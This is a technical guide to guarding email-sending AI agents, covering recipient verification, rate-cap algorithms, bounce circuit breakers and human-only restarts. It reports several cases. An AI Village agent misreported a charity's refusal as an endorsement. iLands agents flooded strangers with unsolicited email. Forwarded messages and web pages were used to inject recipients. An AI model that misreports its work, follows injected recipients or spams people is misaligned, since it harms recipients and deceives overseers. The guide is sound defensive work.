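| Dead addresses in the batch | 100 | 600 |
| Dead addresses that pass | 10 | 60 |
| Live addresses that pass | 855 | 380 |
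| All addresses that pass | 865 | 440 |
| Dead share of those that pass | 1.2% | 13.6% |

In general, if a share $d$ of the batch is dead, and the checker catches a share $c$ of the dead addresses and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of the live ones, then

$$\text{dead share after checking} = \frac{d(1-c)}{d(1-c) + (1-d)(1-f)}$$

The firm would do better to use the good source unchecked, where 10% of addresses are dead, than to check the bad source and still have 13.6% dead. To bring the bad source down to 1.2%, the checker would have to catch about 99.3% of dead addresses. AWS warns that providers may throttle or block accounts with a bounce rate above 10%, so sending to the checked batch from the bad source could still get the firm's account throttled or blocked.

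At 40 messages a day, the good source would produce a dead address about every other day, and the bad source would produce five or six a day. If each one bounced the same day, the firm's limit of three bounces would stop sending on about nine days in ten with the bad source and about one day in 90 with the good one.

The AI Village's source was worse than either. If 40 of its 300 addresses were live, the checker would have passed 38 live ones and 26 dead ones, so about 41% of the remaining emails would still have gone to dead addresses.

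The real gap between sources is probably wider than this, because the calculation assumes that the checker works equally well on both. An agent tends to invent plausible addresses at real organisations, and some of those organisations accept mail for any address, so the checker would miss more of the invented ones. The calculation also counts every live address as a success. A guess such as j.smith@ at a company's domain may reach a J. Smith the sending firm has never heard of, and the checker would report no problem.

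### Tying the address to the person

The agent can identify a recipient by record number instead of address. For example, it can propose a message to lead number 4127, and the gate can fill in the address from that lead's record. An agent limited to record numbers can still pick the wrong lead, but it can't invent a recipient or copy one from a web page.

Several research designs from 2026 get a similar result by tracking where each input to a tool came from. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) sets a separate trust requirement for each part of a request, such as an email's recipient and its text. An agent could then quote a web page in an email but not take the recipient's address from that page. *AGENTCAP* (2026) lets operators require that a sensitive value appear in the user's instructions or in chosen fields of the operator's own software. An address that meets this requirement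 is acceptable even if it also appears on a web page.

When a task requires the agent to find the recipient in something it reads, *Environment Steering* (2026) requires the recipient to match one that the agent did read, so the agent can't invent one. A second check then examines the text for signs that an attacker planted the recipient there. This check relies on judgement and can be wrong, so in an envelope it's safer to look up the recipient in a record when one exists. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, also lists explicit approval as an alternative when the source isn't good enough.

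A record can be out of date. A company may give a former employee's address to a new employee, and an email provider may close an account and let someone else register the name. Mills and Kucherawy (2014), in *The Require-Recipient-Valid-Since Header Field and SMTP Service Extension*, describe the result as mail to "the correct address but the wrong recipient". Their extension to SMTP lets the sender attach the date when it last knew who owned the address. The receiving server rejects the message if the mailbox has changed owners since then.

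The extension works only if every server along the way supports it. If one doesn't, the default is to return the message, so an operator who applied the extension to all mail could lose a lot of legitimate email. The firm can still record when each recipient last wrote from their address or confirmed it. It could, for example, hold messages to anyone who has done neither in the past year for an employee to review.

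Nylas recommends testing how an agent chooses recipients before letting it send anything. In a "dry run", the agent writes messages and chooses recipients, but the gate logs the messages instead of sending them. Nylas suggests doing this for at least 14 days while a person checks the recipients, and considers an agent unready if it would have emailed the wrong person even once.

A dry run can reveal a badly misconfigured system, but it can't show that mistakes will be rare. For the example firm, two weeks at the full rate would give 560 messages. Even if all of them had the right recipient, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 190, at 95% confidence. At 40 messages a day, that would be one email to the wrong person roughly every five days.

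### Recipients supplied by strangers

A genuine record can contain the address of someone who never contacted the firm, because anyone can type another person's address into a demonstration request form. The web server records the request, the lead type is on the allowed list and the address accepts mail, so the gate lets the agent write to that person. If the form has a comments box, the stranger who filled it in may also influence what the agent writes.

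When a request comes through a form, the firm should ask the owner of the address to confirm it. Spamhaus recommends this practice, called confirmed opt-in, to keep mistyped addresses off a list. The firm sends one short message with a link and treats the request as real only after someone follows the link. The message should use fixed text and include nothing typed into the form, since it may reach someone who didn't make the request. Some real customers won't click, and the firm will lose them or have to follow up by hand.

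Forwarded messages carry a similar risk. The text of an email may include an address and a request to send something there, and an agent may follow the request as if it came from its operator. Nylas advises taking a reply's recipients from the From and Reply-To fields of the original message. This stops the body of the email from adding recipients, but the sender controls those fields too. According to the SMTP standard, even "fairly casual users" can forge a message that appears to come from someone else.

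A protocol called DMARC helps receiving systems detect such forgeries. Herr and Levine (2026) set out its current version in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, published in May 2026. A pass indicates that the message came from the domain in its From field. It doesn't identify the writer, and a scammer's own lookalike domain can pass. The gate should therefore also compare the address with the customer's record, and hold the reply if the Reply-To field contains a different address.

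Chatbots can create the same problem when they offer to email a copy of the conversation. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, summarises work by the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire, who found that some customer-service chatbots did not properly check who was asking for a transcript. An attacker could use such a feature to send a chosen victim a deceptive email from the company's real support address, as Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* also explains. The victim's spam filter would be unlikely to block it.

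To keep people from typing in a recipient, a chatbot can send transcripts only to the address in a logged-in customer's account. Visitors without an account can download the transcript instead.

Addresses inside the operator's own organisation need the same treatment. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent had to pass a refund request to its supervisor but had no address for one. It twice asked the customer, played by another model, who replied that it had no idea. A dishonest customer could have given their own address and received whatever the agent wrote to its supervisor, possibly including the internal risk flags on their account. The operator could have prevented this by storing the supervisor's address in the system's settings.

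Requiring every recipient to be tied to a record will block some ordinary requests. A customer may ask the agent to copy in a colleague, or may write from a personal account because their work account is down. The gate can hold these messages for an employee to review, or ask for confirmation at the address already on record before adding the new one.

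## Rate caps: how many messages, counted over what

After the gate confirms the lead type and the address, it checks how many messages the agent has already sent. A rate cap is a maximum number of messages in a period, for one agent, one recipient or a whole organisation. The example firm's caps are 40 messages a day, 8 an hour, and one to the same person in 7 days.

Nylas advises developers to set a rate cap before any other limit, because an agent stuck in a loop is the most damaging failure. In one such case described on tianpan.co, which doesn't name a company, an agent sends 80,000 follow-up emails between 4 and 9 a.m. A cap of 8 an hour would have limited it to 40.

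### Three ways to count

A program can apply a limit of 40 messages a day in several ways, and they allow very different bursts. The simplest is a fixed window, where the gate keeps one count and resets it to zero at midnight.

```
if today's date is not saved_date:
    saved_date = today's date
    count = 0
if count < 40:
    count = count + 1
    send
else:
    hold
```

If a cap of $N$ messages is counted over a fixed window, such as a calendar day, an agent can send up to $2N$ messages in a short period around the reset. With a cap of 40 per day, an agent that has sent nothing all Tuesday can send 40 messages at 23:55 and another 40 at 00:05. That is 80 messages in about ten minutes, within both days' caps.

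This is one reason to add an hourly cap. If the gate allows no more than 8 messages in any 60 minutes, the same 80 messages take at least nine hours. The agent can still send two days' worth in one night, but someone has more time to notice. The hourly cap also helps during the day. At six emails a minute, a rate AI Weirdness called "getting off lightly", an agent with only a daily cap would send its 40 messages in under seven minutes, probably before the firm had processed many of the bounces. With the hourly cap, it would stop after 80 seconds, and most of the bounces that come back quickly would arrive before the ninth message.

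A rolling window removes the problem at midnight. The gate saves the time of each message and counts those from the past 24 hours.

```
delete saved times more than 24 hours old
if number of saved times < 40:
    save the current time
    send
else:
    hold
```

No 24-hour period can now contain more than 40 messages, but the allowance returns at awkward times. If the agent sends all 40 between 2 and 3 p.m. on Monday, it can't answer a Tuesday morning demonstration request until 2 p.m. that day.

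A token bucket spreads the messages out. The gate holds a small stock of permits, called tokens (unrelated to the tokens of text that language models process). New tokens arrive at a steady rate until the bucket is full, and each message uses one.

```
tokens = min(8, tokens + hours_since_last_check * 32/24)
last_check = now
if tokens >= 1:
    tokens = tokens - 1
    send
else:
    hold
```

After a quiet night the agent can send 8 messages at once and then one every 45 minutes. If the bucket holds $b$ tokens and gains $r$ an hour, the number of messages in any period of $T$ hours is

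$$n(T) \le b + rT$$

Here that gives 8 + 32 = 40 messages in 24 hours. Setting the refill to 40 a day, which looks like the obvious choice, would allow 48.

| Method | Most messages in any 24 hours | Most in any 10 minutes | What the gate stores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 40 a day | 80 | 80, around midnight | A count and a date |
| Rolling window, 40 in 24 hours | 40 | 40 | Up to 40 times |
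| Token bucket, 8 tokens, 32 new ones a day | 40 | 8 | A number and a time |

For a firm this small, storing 40 timestamps takes almost no space, so a rolling window is probably the best choice for both the daily and hourly caps. A token bucket suits an agent whose messages can wait, such as one that sends follow-ups, better than one that has to answer a burst of messages on a Monday morning.

### Nylas's sample counter

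Nylas publishes a short program that limits an agent to 50 messages an hour and 200 a day per mailbox. It set these caps well below the mail providers' limits, so a bug that sends too many messages will reach the developer's cap long before Google's. Nylas gives Google's limits as about 500 messages a day for a personal Gmail account and 2,000 for a Workspace account.

The text recommends a fixed window because it is easier to audit, but the code uses a rolling window. It saves the time of each message and counts those sent in the last hour and the last 24 hours. The mistake is on the safe side, because the code never allows more than 200 messages in 24 hours, while a fixed window would allow 400 in as little as six hours around midnight.

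Other differences between the text and the sample program are more serious. The text places the counter in the developer's "own store", separate from the model, but the program keeps its list of send times in memory and loses it in a crash. An agent that crashed after every 49 messages and restarted automatically would never reach the hourly cap, and a program stuck in a loop is quite likely to crash too. The sample also uses one counter for all mailboxes, so ten mailboxes run through it share a single allowance of 200 messages.

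Moving the counter to a shared database fixes the problem with restarts, but the sample still checks the cap before it sends a message and records the message only afterwards. If 49 messages have gone out in the past hour, two copies of the program running at once can both pass the check before either records its message, bringing the total to 51 under a cap of 50.

| Step | Program A | Program B | Recorded messages |
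|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 49 and decides to send | | 49 |
| 2 | | Reads 49 and decides to send | 49 |
| 3 | Sends, then records | | 50 |
| 4 | | Sends, then records | 51 |

Both programs followed the rule, but together they sent one message more than the cap allowed. With 20 copies running, they could send 19 too many. The time between checking the count and recording the send lasts as long as the request to the mail service, so a slow service makes the error more likely. Nylas's hosted service avoids this by reserving a place in the quota before it sends.

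That hosted service, Nylas, also enforces its own default limits, but they do little to protect recipients. It limits an organisation's live applications to a combined 5 requests a second. The agent that sent 80,000 emails in five hours averaged 4.4 a second, so it would have stayed within that limit. The free plan caps each account at 20 messages a day, but the count resets at midnight UTC. That is 4 p.m. in California in winter, so an agent there could use two days' allowance in one afternoon.

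Paid plans have no daily cap unless the customer sets one. An agent on the Essentials plan could use up the organisation's 10,000 emails for the month in about 33 minutes, leaving its other agents unable to send until the next month. On the Pro plan, Nylas bills for extra messages instead of blocking them. If nothing else stopped them, the 80,000 emails would cost about $24 more than the subscription, which is too little to deter anyone. Nylas recommends setting a stricter daily limit for each agent, because an account without one runs at the plan's maximum.

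### What counts as a message

An email can have many recipients. Nylas advises customers to address each message to at most 50 people. At 50 recipients per message, a gate that counts only messages would let an agent capped at 40 a day reach 2,000 people. The gate should count every address in the To, Cc and Bcc fields, or allow only one recipient per message.

Agents can also cause email without calling the send function. Calendar invitations, changes and cancellations all arrive in people's inboxes. Nylas counts these towards its daily quota, along with drafts and anything a connected mail program sends. An operator's own cap needs to include them too, or an agent that has used up its 40 emails can keep inviting people to meetings.

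Retries are harder to count. Amazon's SES, for example, can report an error for a message it has sent, and a program that then retries sends a second copy. Nylas prevents this with an idempotency key, a code that lets the mail service recognise a repeated request. Its sample program computes the key from the ID of the incoming message and the action taken. Each retry of the same reply therefore has the same key, and the service returns the first result without sending again. A first message has no incoming message, so the gate would need to build the key from something else, such as the lead number and the step in the follow-up sequence.

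*Deliverability leads the market for agents* (2026), an article from the software catalogue APIs.io, reports that 23.1% of the 26 email deliverability providers it lists document how to avoid sending a message twice. Without a key, the gate should count an unclear result as a sent message and not retry automatically. The firm may lose a message that way, but automatic retries would send some people the same message twice.

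First messages and follow-ups need separate caps because they burden people differently. A follow-up goes to someone who has so far chosen not to answer. If the firm sends each lead one message and two follow-ups, its 40 messages a day are enough for about 13 new leads. Under a single cap, follow-ups to leads who haven't answered could use up the morning's allowance before the agent gets to someone who is waiting for a reply.

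The firm's limit of one message per person in 7 days has a similar flaw. Someone who answers the agent's email with "Does Tuesday work?" would have to wait a week for a reply unless an employee stepped in. Counting only the messages sent since the person last wrote would work better. The gate would still need to cap replies in each conversation, perhaps at five a day, because an agent and another company's automatic responder could otherwise keep answering each other indefinitely.

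The operator also has to decide what happens to messages over the cap. Nylas queues messages that exceed its per-second limit and drops any it can't send within 90 seconds. Queuing for a day or more is riskier. If an agent proposes 100 messages a day under a daily cap of 40, the queue grows by 60 a day. After a week it holds 420 messages, which would take more than ten days to send. Some will be out of date by the time they go out. If the agent was malfunctioning, its faulty messages will keep going out even after someone repairs the agent. The gate should therefore drop queued messages after a day or so, and repeat every check on a message just before sending it.

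Messages that the gate blocks don't count towards the cap. Nylas checks the recipient before the cap so that a forbidden address doesn't use up the allowance. But an agent that proposes 500 emails to forbidden addresses in an hour has clearly gone wrong even though it sent none of them, so it's worth counting proposals separately and alerting someone when the number jumps.

### The iLands emails

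Each cap described so far applies to a single agent. In September 2026, journalists and academics began to complain about emails from iLands, a platform where people create AI agents that have to earn their own computing costs. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, wrote that month that the platform had more than 27,000 agents. An agent started with 3,000 to 10,000 of the platform's own tokens, worth about a tenth of a cent each, and spent an average of about 230 a day on computing. One that earned nothing would run out in two to six weeks. Many agents looked for paid work by emailing strangers.

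The emails disclosed that AI agents had sent them, but people still received many of them. Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who studies AI consciousness, said he had received roughly 40 in a week, some within half an hour of each other (Koebler, 2026, *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*). Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most asked for money in some way. The journalist Ernie Smith reported over a dozen in three days, all from the same sending domain (Tedium, 2026, *The Worst Spam Emails*). The technology site Futurism got more than a dozen in six weeks (Tangermann, 2026, *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*).

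These are recipients' own rough counts. An iLands agent made this point about Smith's article in favour_ilands, in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, noting that the article also gives the figure "half a dozen times in two days". Only the platform's logs could show how many emails went out in total.

Tang apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". By that account, each agent chose Sebo without being told to and without coordinating with the others. This is plausible because agents that search the same web for someone interested in AI minds will tend to find the same few professors, and an agent that emails one of them would normally have no record that 39 others have done so.

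The platform added an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that it works for a single email or for all iLands emails. Tang said three more controls were under review: rate limits, controls to stop contact, and "cross-agent deduplication". The last presumably means blocking a message when another agent has already sent a similar one.

People who didn't use the link kept getting emails. In December, Koebler (2026) reported in *Viral AI Agents Are Obsessed With Explaining How Bad They Are* that several still arrived each day and that hundreds had come so far. Many were now pitches for articles about how the agents had failed to earn anything. An unsubscribe link leaves it to each recipient to stop the messages, and it can't prevent the first one.

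### Why a cap per agent did not protect Sebo

If each of the platform's 27,000 agents sent one email a day, spread evenly over a million people, each person would get one about every five weeks, which most would hardly notice. But the agents don't spread their emails evenly. The 40 emails Sebo received needed only 40 agents, about 0.15% of the total, to write to him once each. Even a limit of one email per agent per week, far stricter than anything Nylas suggests, would have allowed all of them.

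The platform has also grown. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* reports 77,508 active agents as of 23 October 2026, nearly three times Tang's figure from September. An unchanged per-agent cap would have allowed nearly three times as many messages in total.

Individual agents can be quite restrained. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) follows the public log of Valdris, an iLands agent trying to sell a game adventure. On 11 September it emailed the games site Rascal. The next day it read in another site's guidelines that the site didn't accept AI-generated work, and didn't write. It looked up contact details for three more outlets on the 15th, and on the 16th it recorded that Rascal had said no. A cap of one email a day would have made little or no difference to Valdris, but Rascal's staff still had to deal with an unwanted email, and one of them answered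 it without realising that the sender was an AI.

Kgomo argues in *When the Senders Are Machines* that better messages make this problem worse. People can dismiss a generic pitch after half a sentence, but a specific criticism of their own project takes some thought. Each such email may deserve a moment's attention on its own, but the recipient doesn't have time for all of them. If so, no check on a single message or a single agent can protect the recipient's time, and someone has to count the messages arriving at each address.

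### Counting per recipient, domain and platform

A platform can count messages per recipient because all its agents' mail passes through its systems. When Koebler asked iLands for comment in December, Tang looked up all the platform's interactions with the reporter, so the company seems to have the records it would need. If iLands had capped unsolicited email at one per recipient per week across all its agents, Sebo would have received one instead of 40.

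The platform would then have to choose which agent sends that email. The easiest rule is first come, first served, but it rewards the fastest agent and may block a message the person would have wanted. Choosing the most relevant message requires judgement, and a model making that choice could be wrong or swayed by flattery. Deduplication based on the text would probably do less than a cap, because forty emails about AI consciousness can all be worded differently.

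A cap per person also needs a way to recognise when several addresses belong to one person, and it doesn't limit the total sent to colleagues who share the work of reading pitches. A cap per organisation helps limit that total. The gate can count all messages to a company's domain, but it has to exclude domains such as gmail.com, whose users are unrelated.

Mail companies more often count by the sender's domain. Zoho, which sells marketing software, will limit domains without authentication to 5,000 emails a day from 14 December 2026 (Touil, 2026, *Zoho Caps Unauthenticated Sender Domains at 5,000 Emails a Day*). A cap like this can protect the domain's reputation and the provider's other customers, but a limit of 5,000 a day does very little for recipients.

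The reason to count messages across a whole platform is that senders who share equipment also share its problems, so a careful sender can lose mail without having done anything wrong. Touil (2026), in *Iterable Shared SES Pool Rate Limited*, reports that mail sent through a group of servers shared by customers of Iterable, another marketing service, had been rate-limited since 13 November. Messages arrived late or bounced, mostly at Gmail addresses.

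| The cap applies to | What it prevents | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent | One agent sending thousands of messages | Thousands of agents sending one message each |
| Each recipient, across all agents | Many agents writing to one person | One message each to a very large number of strangers |
| Each sending domain | Volume that would ruin the domain's reputation | The same volume spread over several domains |
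| The whole platform | Growth in the total as agents join | One agent using up everyone's allowance, or 40 emails to one professor |

An operator with more than one agent needs at least the per-agent and per-recipient caps, and both must use records that cover every agent. The example firm has only one agent, so its limit of one message per person in 7 days is enough. That limit would no longer be enough if the firm added a second agent with its own counter.

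A platform can count the messages it sends, but not those sent by other platforms. In a post for DB Pro, JayJay shows two AI emails he received after commenting on Hacker News, which came from different services, one of them iLands. If ten services each allowed one email per person per week, a popular target could get ten a week. Only the recipient's mail provider sees all the messages, and it can filter them but can't tell the agents to write to someone else.

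### Choosing the number

*I got rate-limited by my own email provider* (Grove, 2026) describes an AI-run business that sent email without any caps. The AI agent acting as its chief executive reports sending over 5,000 emails in 90 days, which produced roughly ten replies from people and no revenue. The agent had to apologise to four recipients, a newsletter editor complained twice about spam, and the business's email provider eventually limited its account. The post went out without human review and advertises guides to running AI agents, so the figures may not be reliable, although they aren't flattering.

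The agent proposed a limit of 10 cold emails a day, down from more than 50, and 7 days between emails to the same person, up from two or three. It didn't explain how it chose either number. At 10 a day, the business would have sent 900 emails in the same period and, at the same reply rate, received about two replies. A cap reduces the number of people who get an unwanted message but doesn't make the messages more welcome. The post also proposes that a person approve every first contact. The cap would then mainly limit how much the reviewer has to read, and ten drafts a day is few enough to read properly.

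Nylas starts from the mail providers' sending limits. That is a sensible way to protect an account, but 200 emails a day is 73,000 a year from one mailbox, and a provider's limit doesn't measure whether anyone wants the emails.

For agents that only write to people who have done something to invite it, the operator can set the cap from its own records. Suppose it normally has reason to send about 25 messages a day and sets the cap at 40. If requests arrive independently, chance alone would push it past 40 on about one day in 500. Reaching the cap is then good evidence that something is wrong, and an employee should investigate before raising it. If the normal number were 35, the operator would exceed 40 about one day in six, and employees would soon learn to ignore the alert.

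The operator should also work out how many bad messages could go out before anyone notices. Suppose the firm's agent starts sending nonsense at 6 p.m. on a Friday, having sent nothing earlier that day, and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday. No message bounces, so the breaker doesn't stop it. With a fixed daily window, the agent can send 40 messages on each of four calendar days, or 160. With a rolling 24-hour window, it can send 120. If the owner is willing to apologise to 30 people but not to 120, the cap should be 10 in any 24 hours, or someone should check on Saturday and Sunday.

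This method gives a lower cap for riskier messages. A wrong time in a demonstration reminder is easy to correct, so the owner may accept 120 of them. A false claim about a customer's contract is much worse, and Nylas advises against unreviewed sending for anything that commits a company to money or legal positions, whatever the cap. A new agent should also start with a lower cap than an established one. Nylas suggests 5 messages an hour on the first day. Someone can read all of that day's messages by the next morning and decide whether to raise the cap.

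## Stopping on bounces and complaints

Unlike a rate cap, which counts every message, the circuit breaker counts only failures. In the example firm, it stops the agent at the third hard bounce in a day. That threshold is the firm's stop-loss, the amount of measured harm at which sending must stop.

### From stock markets to software

The term "stop-loss" comes from trading, where an investor can place an order to sell a share once its price falls to a chosen level, the stop price. *Understanding Order Types*, a bulletin from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, warns that the shares may sell for much less than the stop price and that a brief dip can trigger the order. A stop-loss that halts email after three bounces has the same two weaknesses, because more messages can go out before the third bounce arrives and because three bounces can happen by chance.

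Stock exchanges introduced circuit breakers in 1988, after the October 1987 crash, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading*. According to the SEC, under current US rules a one-day fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index halts trading for 15 minutes if it happens before 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

In software, a circuit breaker stops one program from repeatedly calling another that has failed. *Circuit Breaker* (2014) credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the idea. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker pattern* describes three states. While the breaker is closed, it lets calls through and counts recent failures. Too many failures open it, and further calls fail immediately without reaching the other program. After a set time, the breaker becomes half-open and lets a few trial calls through. It closes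 if they succeed and opens again if any fail.

This design needs changes before it suits email. A crashed server often recovers while the breaker is open, so it makes sense to try again after a set time. But a list of invented addresses will be just as bad an hour later, and each trial call would send an email to a real or invented person.

The way the software counts failures can also be wrong for email. The sample code in *Circuit Breaker* resets the failure count to zero after any successful call. If the firm copied that code with a limit of three, sending would stop only after three bounces in a row. With 15% of addresses dead, that would take about 350 messages on average, or nearly nine days.

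The comparison with trading fails in a more basic way. An investor whose stop-loss order goes through has sold the shares and keeps the remaining money. The firm can't take back messages it has sent, so the breaker can only protect people the agent hasn't written to yet. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) separates enforcement, which constrains an action before it happens, from rollback and compensation, which deal with its effects afterwards. A delivered email can't be rolled back, and compensation usually means sending another email to apologize.

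### The providers' own limits

Sending services and mailbox providers also set their own limits. According to AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs*, SES puts an account under review at a 5% bounce rate or a 0.1% complaint rate, and may stop its mail at a 10% bounce rate or a 0.5% complaint rate.

Gmail and Yahoo publish limits for complaints but not for bounces. Google's *Email sender guidelines* requires all senders to keep their spam rate below 0.3%. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* is stricter for bulk senders, meaning any domain that has ever sent close to 5,000 messages in a day to personal Gmail accounts. Rates above 0.1% hurt their delivery, and above 0.3% they can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row. Yahoo's *Sender Requirements & Recommendations* also sets a 0.3% limit for all senders, and the email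 vendor Palisade found that limit still in place for bulk senders in July 2026.

Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* forbids senders from retrying a message after a permanent delivery failure, but it sets no numerical limit on bounces or complaints. It also requires domains that send more than 5,000 emails a day to Outlook.com to prove that their mail is genuine.

| Provider | Hard bounces | Complaints |
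|---|---|---|
| Amazon SES | Advises under 2%; review at 5%; may pause at 10% | Advises under 0.1%; review at 0.1%; may pause at 0.5% |
| Gmail | No figure | Advises under 0.1%; limit of 0.3% |
| Yahoo | No figure | Limit of 0.3% |
| Outlook.com | No figure | No figure |

The firm's agent sends far fewer than 5,000 messages a day, but Google counts all mail from the same main domain. A large newsletter could therefore make the whole firm a bulk sender, and that status never expires.

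The firm can't calculate its official SES bounce and complaint rates because SES measures them over a "representative volume" that differs for each customer and may go back further than the customer's own statistics. SES leaves temporary failures out of the bounce rate, and it bases the complaint rate only on mail to providers that report complaints.

The operator's automatic stop should trigger before the provider's, because an operator can lift its own pause as soon as it has fixed the problem. Nylas's agent mailboxes use the same limits as SES. Muhammad explains in *Designing Send Limits for AI Agents* that a Nylas account can be under review while every send still succeeds, so the developer's program gets no warning before the pause. The pause then lasts until Nylas's support staff accept the customer's explanation. Muhammad recommends stopping at about half the platform's thresholds.

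SES customers can automate this. AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending* explains how to stop either the whole account or one group of messages when the bounce or complaint rate exceeds a threshold the customer sets. This works well for large senders, but a firm that sends 40 messages a day should count bounces instead of using a rate.

### How often three bounces would stop the firm

If each message bounces with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least three bounces among 40 is

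$$P(\text{trip}) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{40}{k} p^k (1-p)^{40-k}$$

If the true bounce rate is 2%, the most that AWS recommends, the firm's breaker trips falsely on 4.6% of days. If the true rate is 15%, it trips on 95% of days, and the third bounce comes after 3/0.15 = 20 messages on average.

The same formula gives the results of other limits.

| Stop at | Days stopped at a 2% rate | At 5% | At 15% |
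|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd bounce | 19% | 60% | 99% |
| 3rd bounce | 4.6% | 32% | 95% |
| 4th bounce | 0.8% | 14% | 87% |
| 5th bounce | 0.1% | 5% | 74% |

Stopping at the third bounce is reasonable for this firm. Stopping at the second would interrupt healthy mail about once a week, and stopping at the fifth would miss a quarter of very bad days. Real bounces also tend to come in groups. If three of the firm's contacts worked for a company that has closed, their addresses may all fail on the same morning and trip the breaker, even though they share a single cause. An employee can see that in a minute by reading the addresses.

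A daily count can't detect a bounce problem that stays below its limit each day. An agent that gets two hard bounces every day and has a 5% bounce rate qualifies for an SES review but never trips a breaker set to three. The firm can add a second counter that stops sending at 10 bounces in the last 400 messages, which is Muhammad's half of the 5% threshold. This would stop the agent on the fifth day. If the firm's normal bounce rate is 1%, at least 10 of the last 400 messages will bounce by chance less than 1% of the time. At 2%, this will happen more than a quarter of the time, and the firm would need a higher limit or better addresses.

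### Why percentages mislead at low volume

Suppose the firm instead set the gate to stop the agent when the day's bounce rate reached 5%. A single bounce in the first 20 messages would stop the agent, since one in 20 is 5%. With a healthy 2% bounce rate, that happens on a third of days. The operator could require a minimum number of messages before the rule applies, but the agent could then send that many to dead addresses.

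Percentages are even less useful for complaints. tianpan.co suggests suspending an agent at a complaint rate of 0.05%, or one complaint in 2,000 messages. The firm takes 50 days to send that many, so its first complaint would almost always reach that threshold. Muhammad, in *Protecting Sender Reputation When Agents Send Email*, calculates that two complaints in 2,000 messages put a Nylas account under review and ten get it paused. Even after 1,000 messages without a complaint, the firm's true complaint rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

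A small sender should therefore treat each complaint as an individual event. The firm could have an employee read the message that prompted each complaint and stop the agent at the second complaint in 30 days.

### What a sequential test adds

A sequential test updates its evidence after every message and stops as soon as there is enough. The statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard version in the 1940s. To apply it here, the firm chooses a healthy rate, say 2%, and a bad one, say 15%. A bounce is 7.5 times as likely at the bad rate, while a message that doesn't bounce is only 0.87 times as likely. Taking logarithms and rescaling gives a simple score, in the variant that statisticians use for continuous monitoring:

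```
if the message bounced:
    score = score + 14
else:
    score = max(0, score - 1)
if score >= 32:
    open the breaker
```

This breaker trips when three bounces occur with no more than 10 good messages between the first and the third. At a 2% bounce rate, it gives a false alarm about every 51 days, compared with every 22 days for the firm's daily count. At a 15% bounce rate, it trips after about 25 messages, compared with 21 for the daily count.

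The firm could get a similar trade-off by stopping at the fourth bounce in a day, but the score still works when the volume changes. On days with only 10 messages, a limit of three bounces catches a 15% bounce rate just 18% of the time, because the count restarts each midnight, whereas the score carries over. If the firm grew to 400 messages a day, that limit would stop healthy mail almost daily, and someone would have to choose a new one.

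The score is harder to explain to the employee who decides whether to restart the agent. It doesn't catch the steady two bounces a day either, because 19 good messages cancel each bounce. For a firm of this size, a daily count and a count over 400 messages are probably enough.

### Late bounces

These calculations assume that each bounce reaches the gate immediately. If bounces take an hour to come back, the agent can send another 8 messages after the one that should have been its last. With a 15% bounce rate, it would send 28 messages on average instead of 20. The number of extra messages is the sending rate multiplied by the delay, so the hourly cap also limits how far the agent can overshoot the stop-loss.

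Some bounces take much longer. Twilio, another email service, warns that a message that bounces late can have both a delivery and a bounce on record. A gate that uses the sequential score should correct the score when this happens.

If a mail server retries an address for five days before reporting a failure, the firm's agent could send 200 more messages in that time. When the agent starts on a new list of addresses, such as attendees of a recent event, the firm can have it write to the first eight and wait a day before continuing. This would catch most bad lists, though not every slow failure.

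The gate should count a bounce on the day it arrives. If it counted bounces that arrived on Tuesday toward Monday, when the messages were sent, Monday's count might reach three only after that day's sending was over.

The gate should also record the reason for each failure. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes a permanent rejection that high-volume senders get when their domain fails authentication. The recipient's address may be valid, so the gate shouldn't add it to the suppression list, but the agent should still stop because every message to Outlook.com may be failing.

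### Who may restart sending

The count resets to zero at midnight, but the breaker must stay open. If it closed automatically, an agent with a 15% bounce rate would send about 20 messages each morning, get three bounces, and stop. The breaker would trip nearly every day, while the firm's bounce rate stayed above the level at which SES may pause an account.

Only a person, not the agent, should restart sending, and only after finding the cause. AWS requires a customer who wants a paused account back to explain the root cause, the changes already made, and how those changes will prevent the problem from recurring. Planned changes don't count. The firm can require the same explanation. An employee would read the bounce notices, find out where each address came from, remove the remaining addresses from any bad source, and write down the answers. If the three bounced addresses belonged to unrelated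 old customers, the employee can record a false alarm and restart the agent.

The agent shouldn't be able to reset the breaker, because it may have caused the problem and has been told to send messages. Its explanation may also be wrong. One agent in the AI Village reported a charity's refusal as an endorsement, and an agent could similarly report that it had fixed its address list when it hadn't. It can be useful to let the agent open the breaker to stop sending, since a mistake would only delay some mail.

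After the reset, the firm may want a half-open period in which the agent sends a few messages and waits. Google has a similar procedure for senders that exceed their Gmail quota, telling them to wait at least ten minutes, identify the cause, resume over a single connection and add others one at a time. That works because a quota recovers with time. A short trial is much weaker evidence about a list of addresses. If the true bounce rate is still 15%, there is a 44% chance that five trial messages all get through. With twenty messages the chance falls to about 4%, but by then the agent has sent half a day's mail. The firm therefore still needs to find the cause, and can use the trial to confirm the repair.

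Bounces for messages sent before the stop may also keep arriving after the restart. The gate can identify them by message ID and leave them out of the new count, so the breaker doesn't trip again over a problem someone has already fixed.

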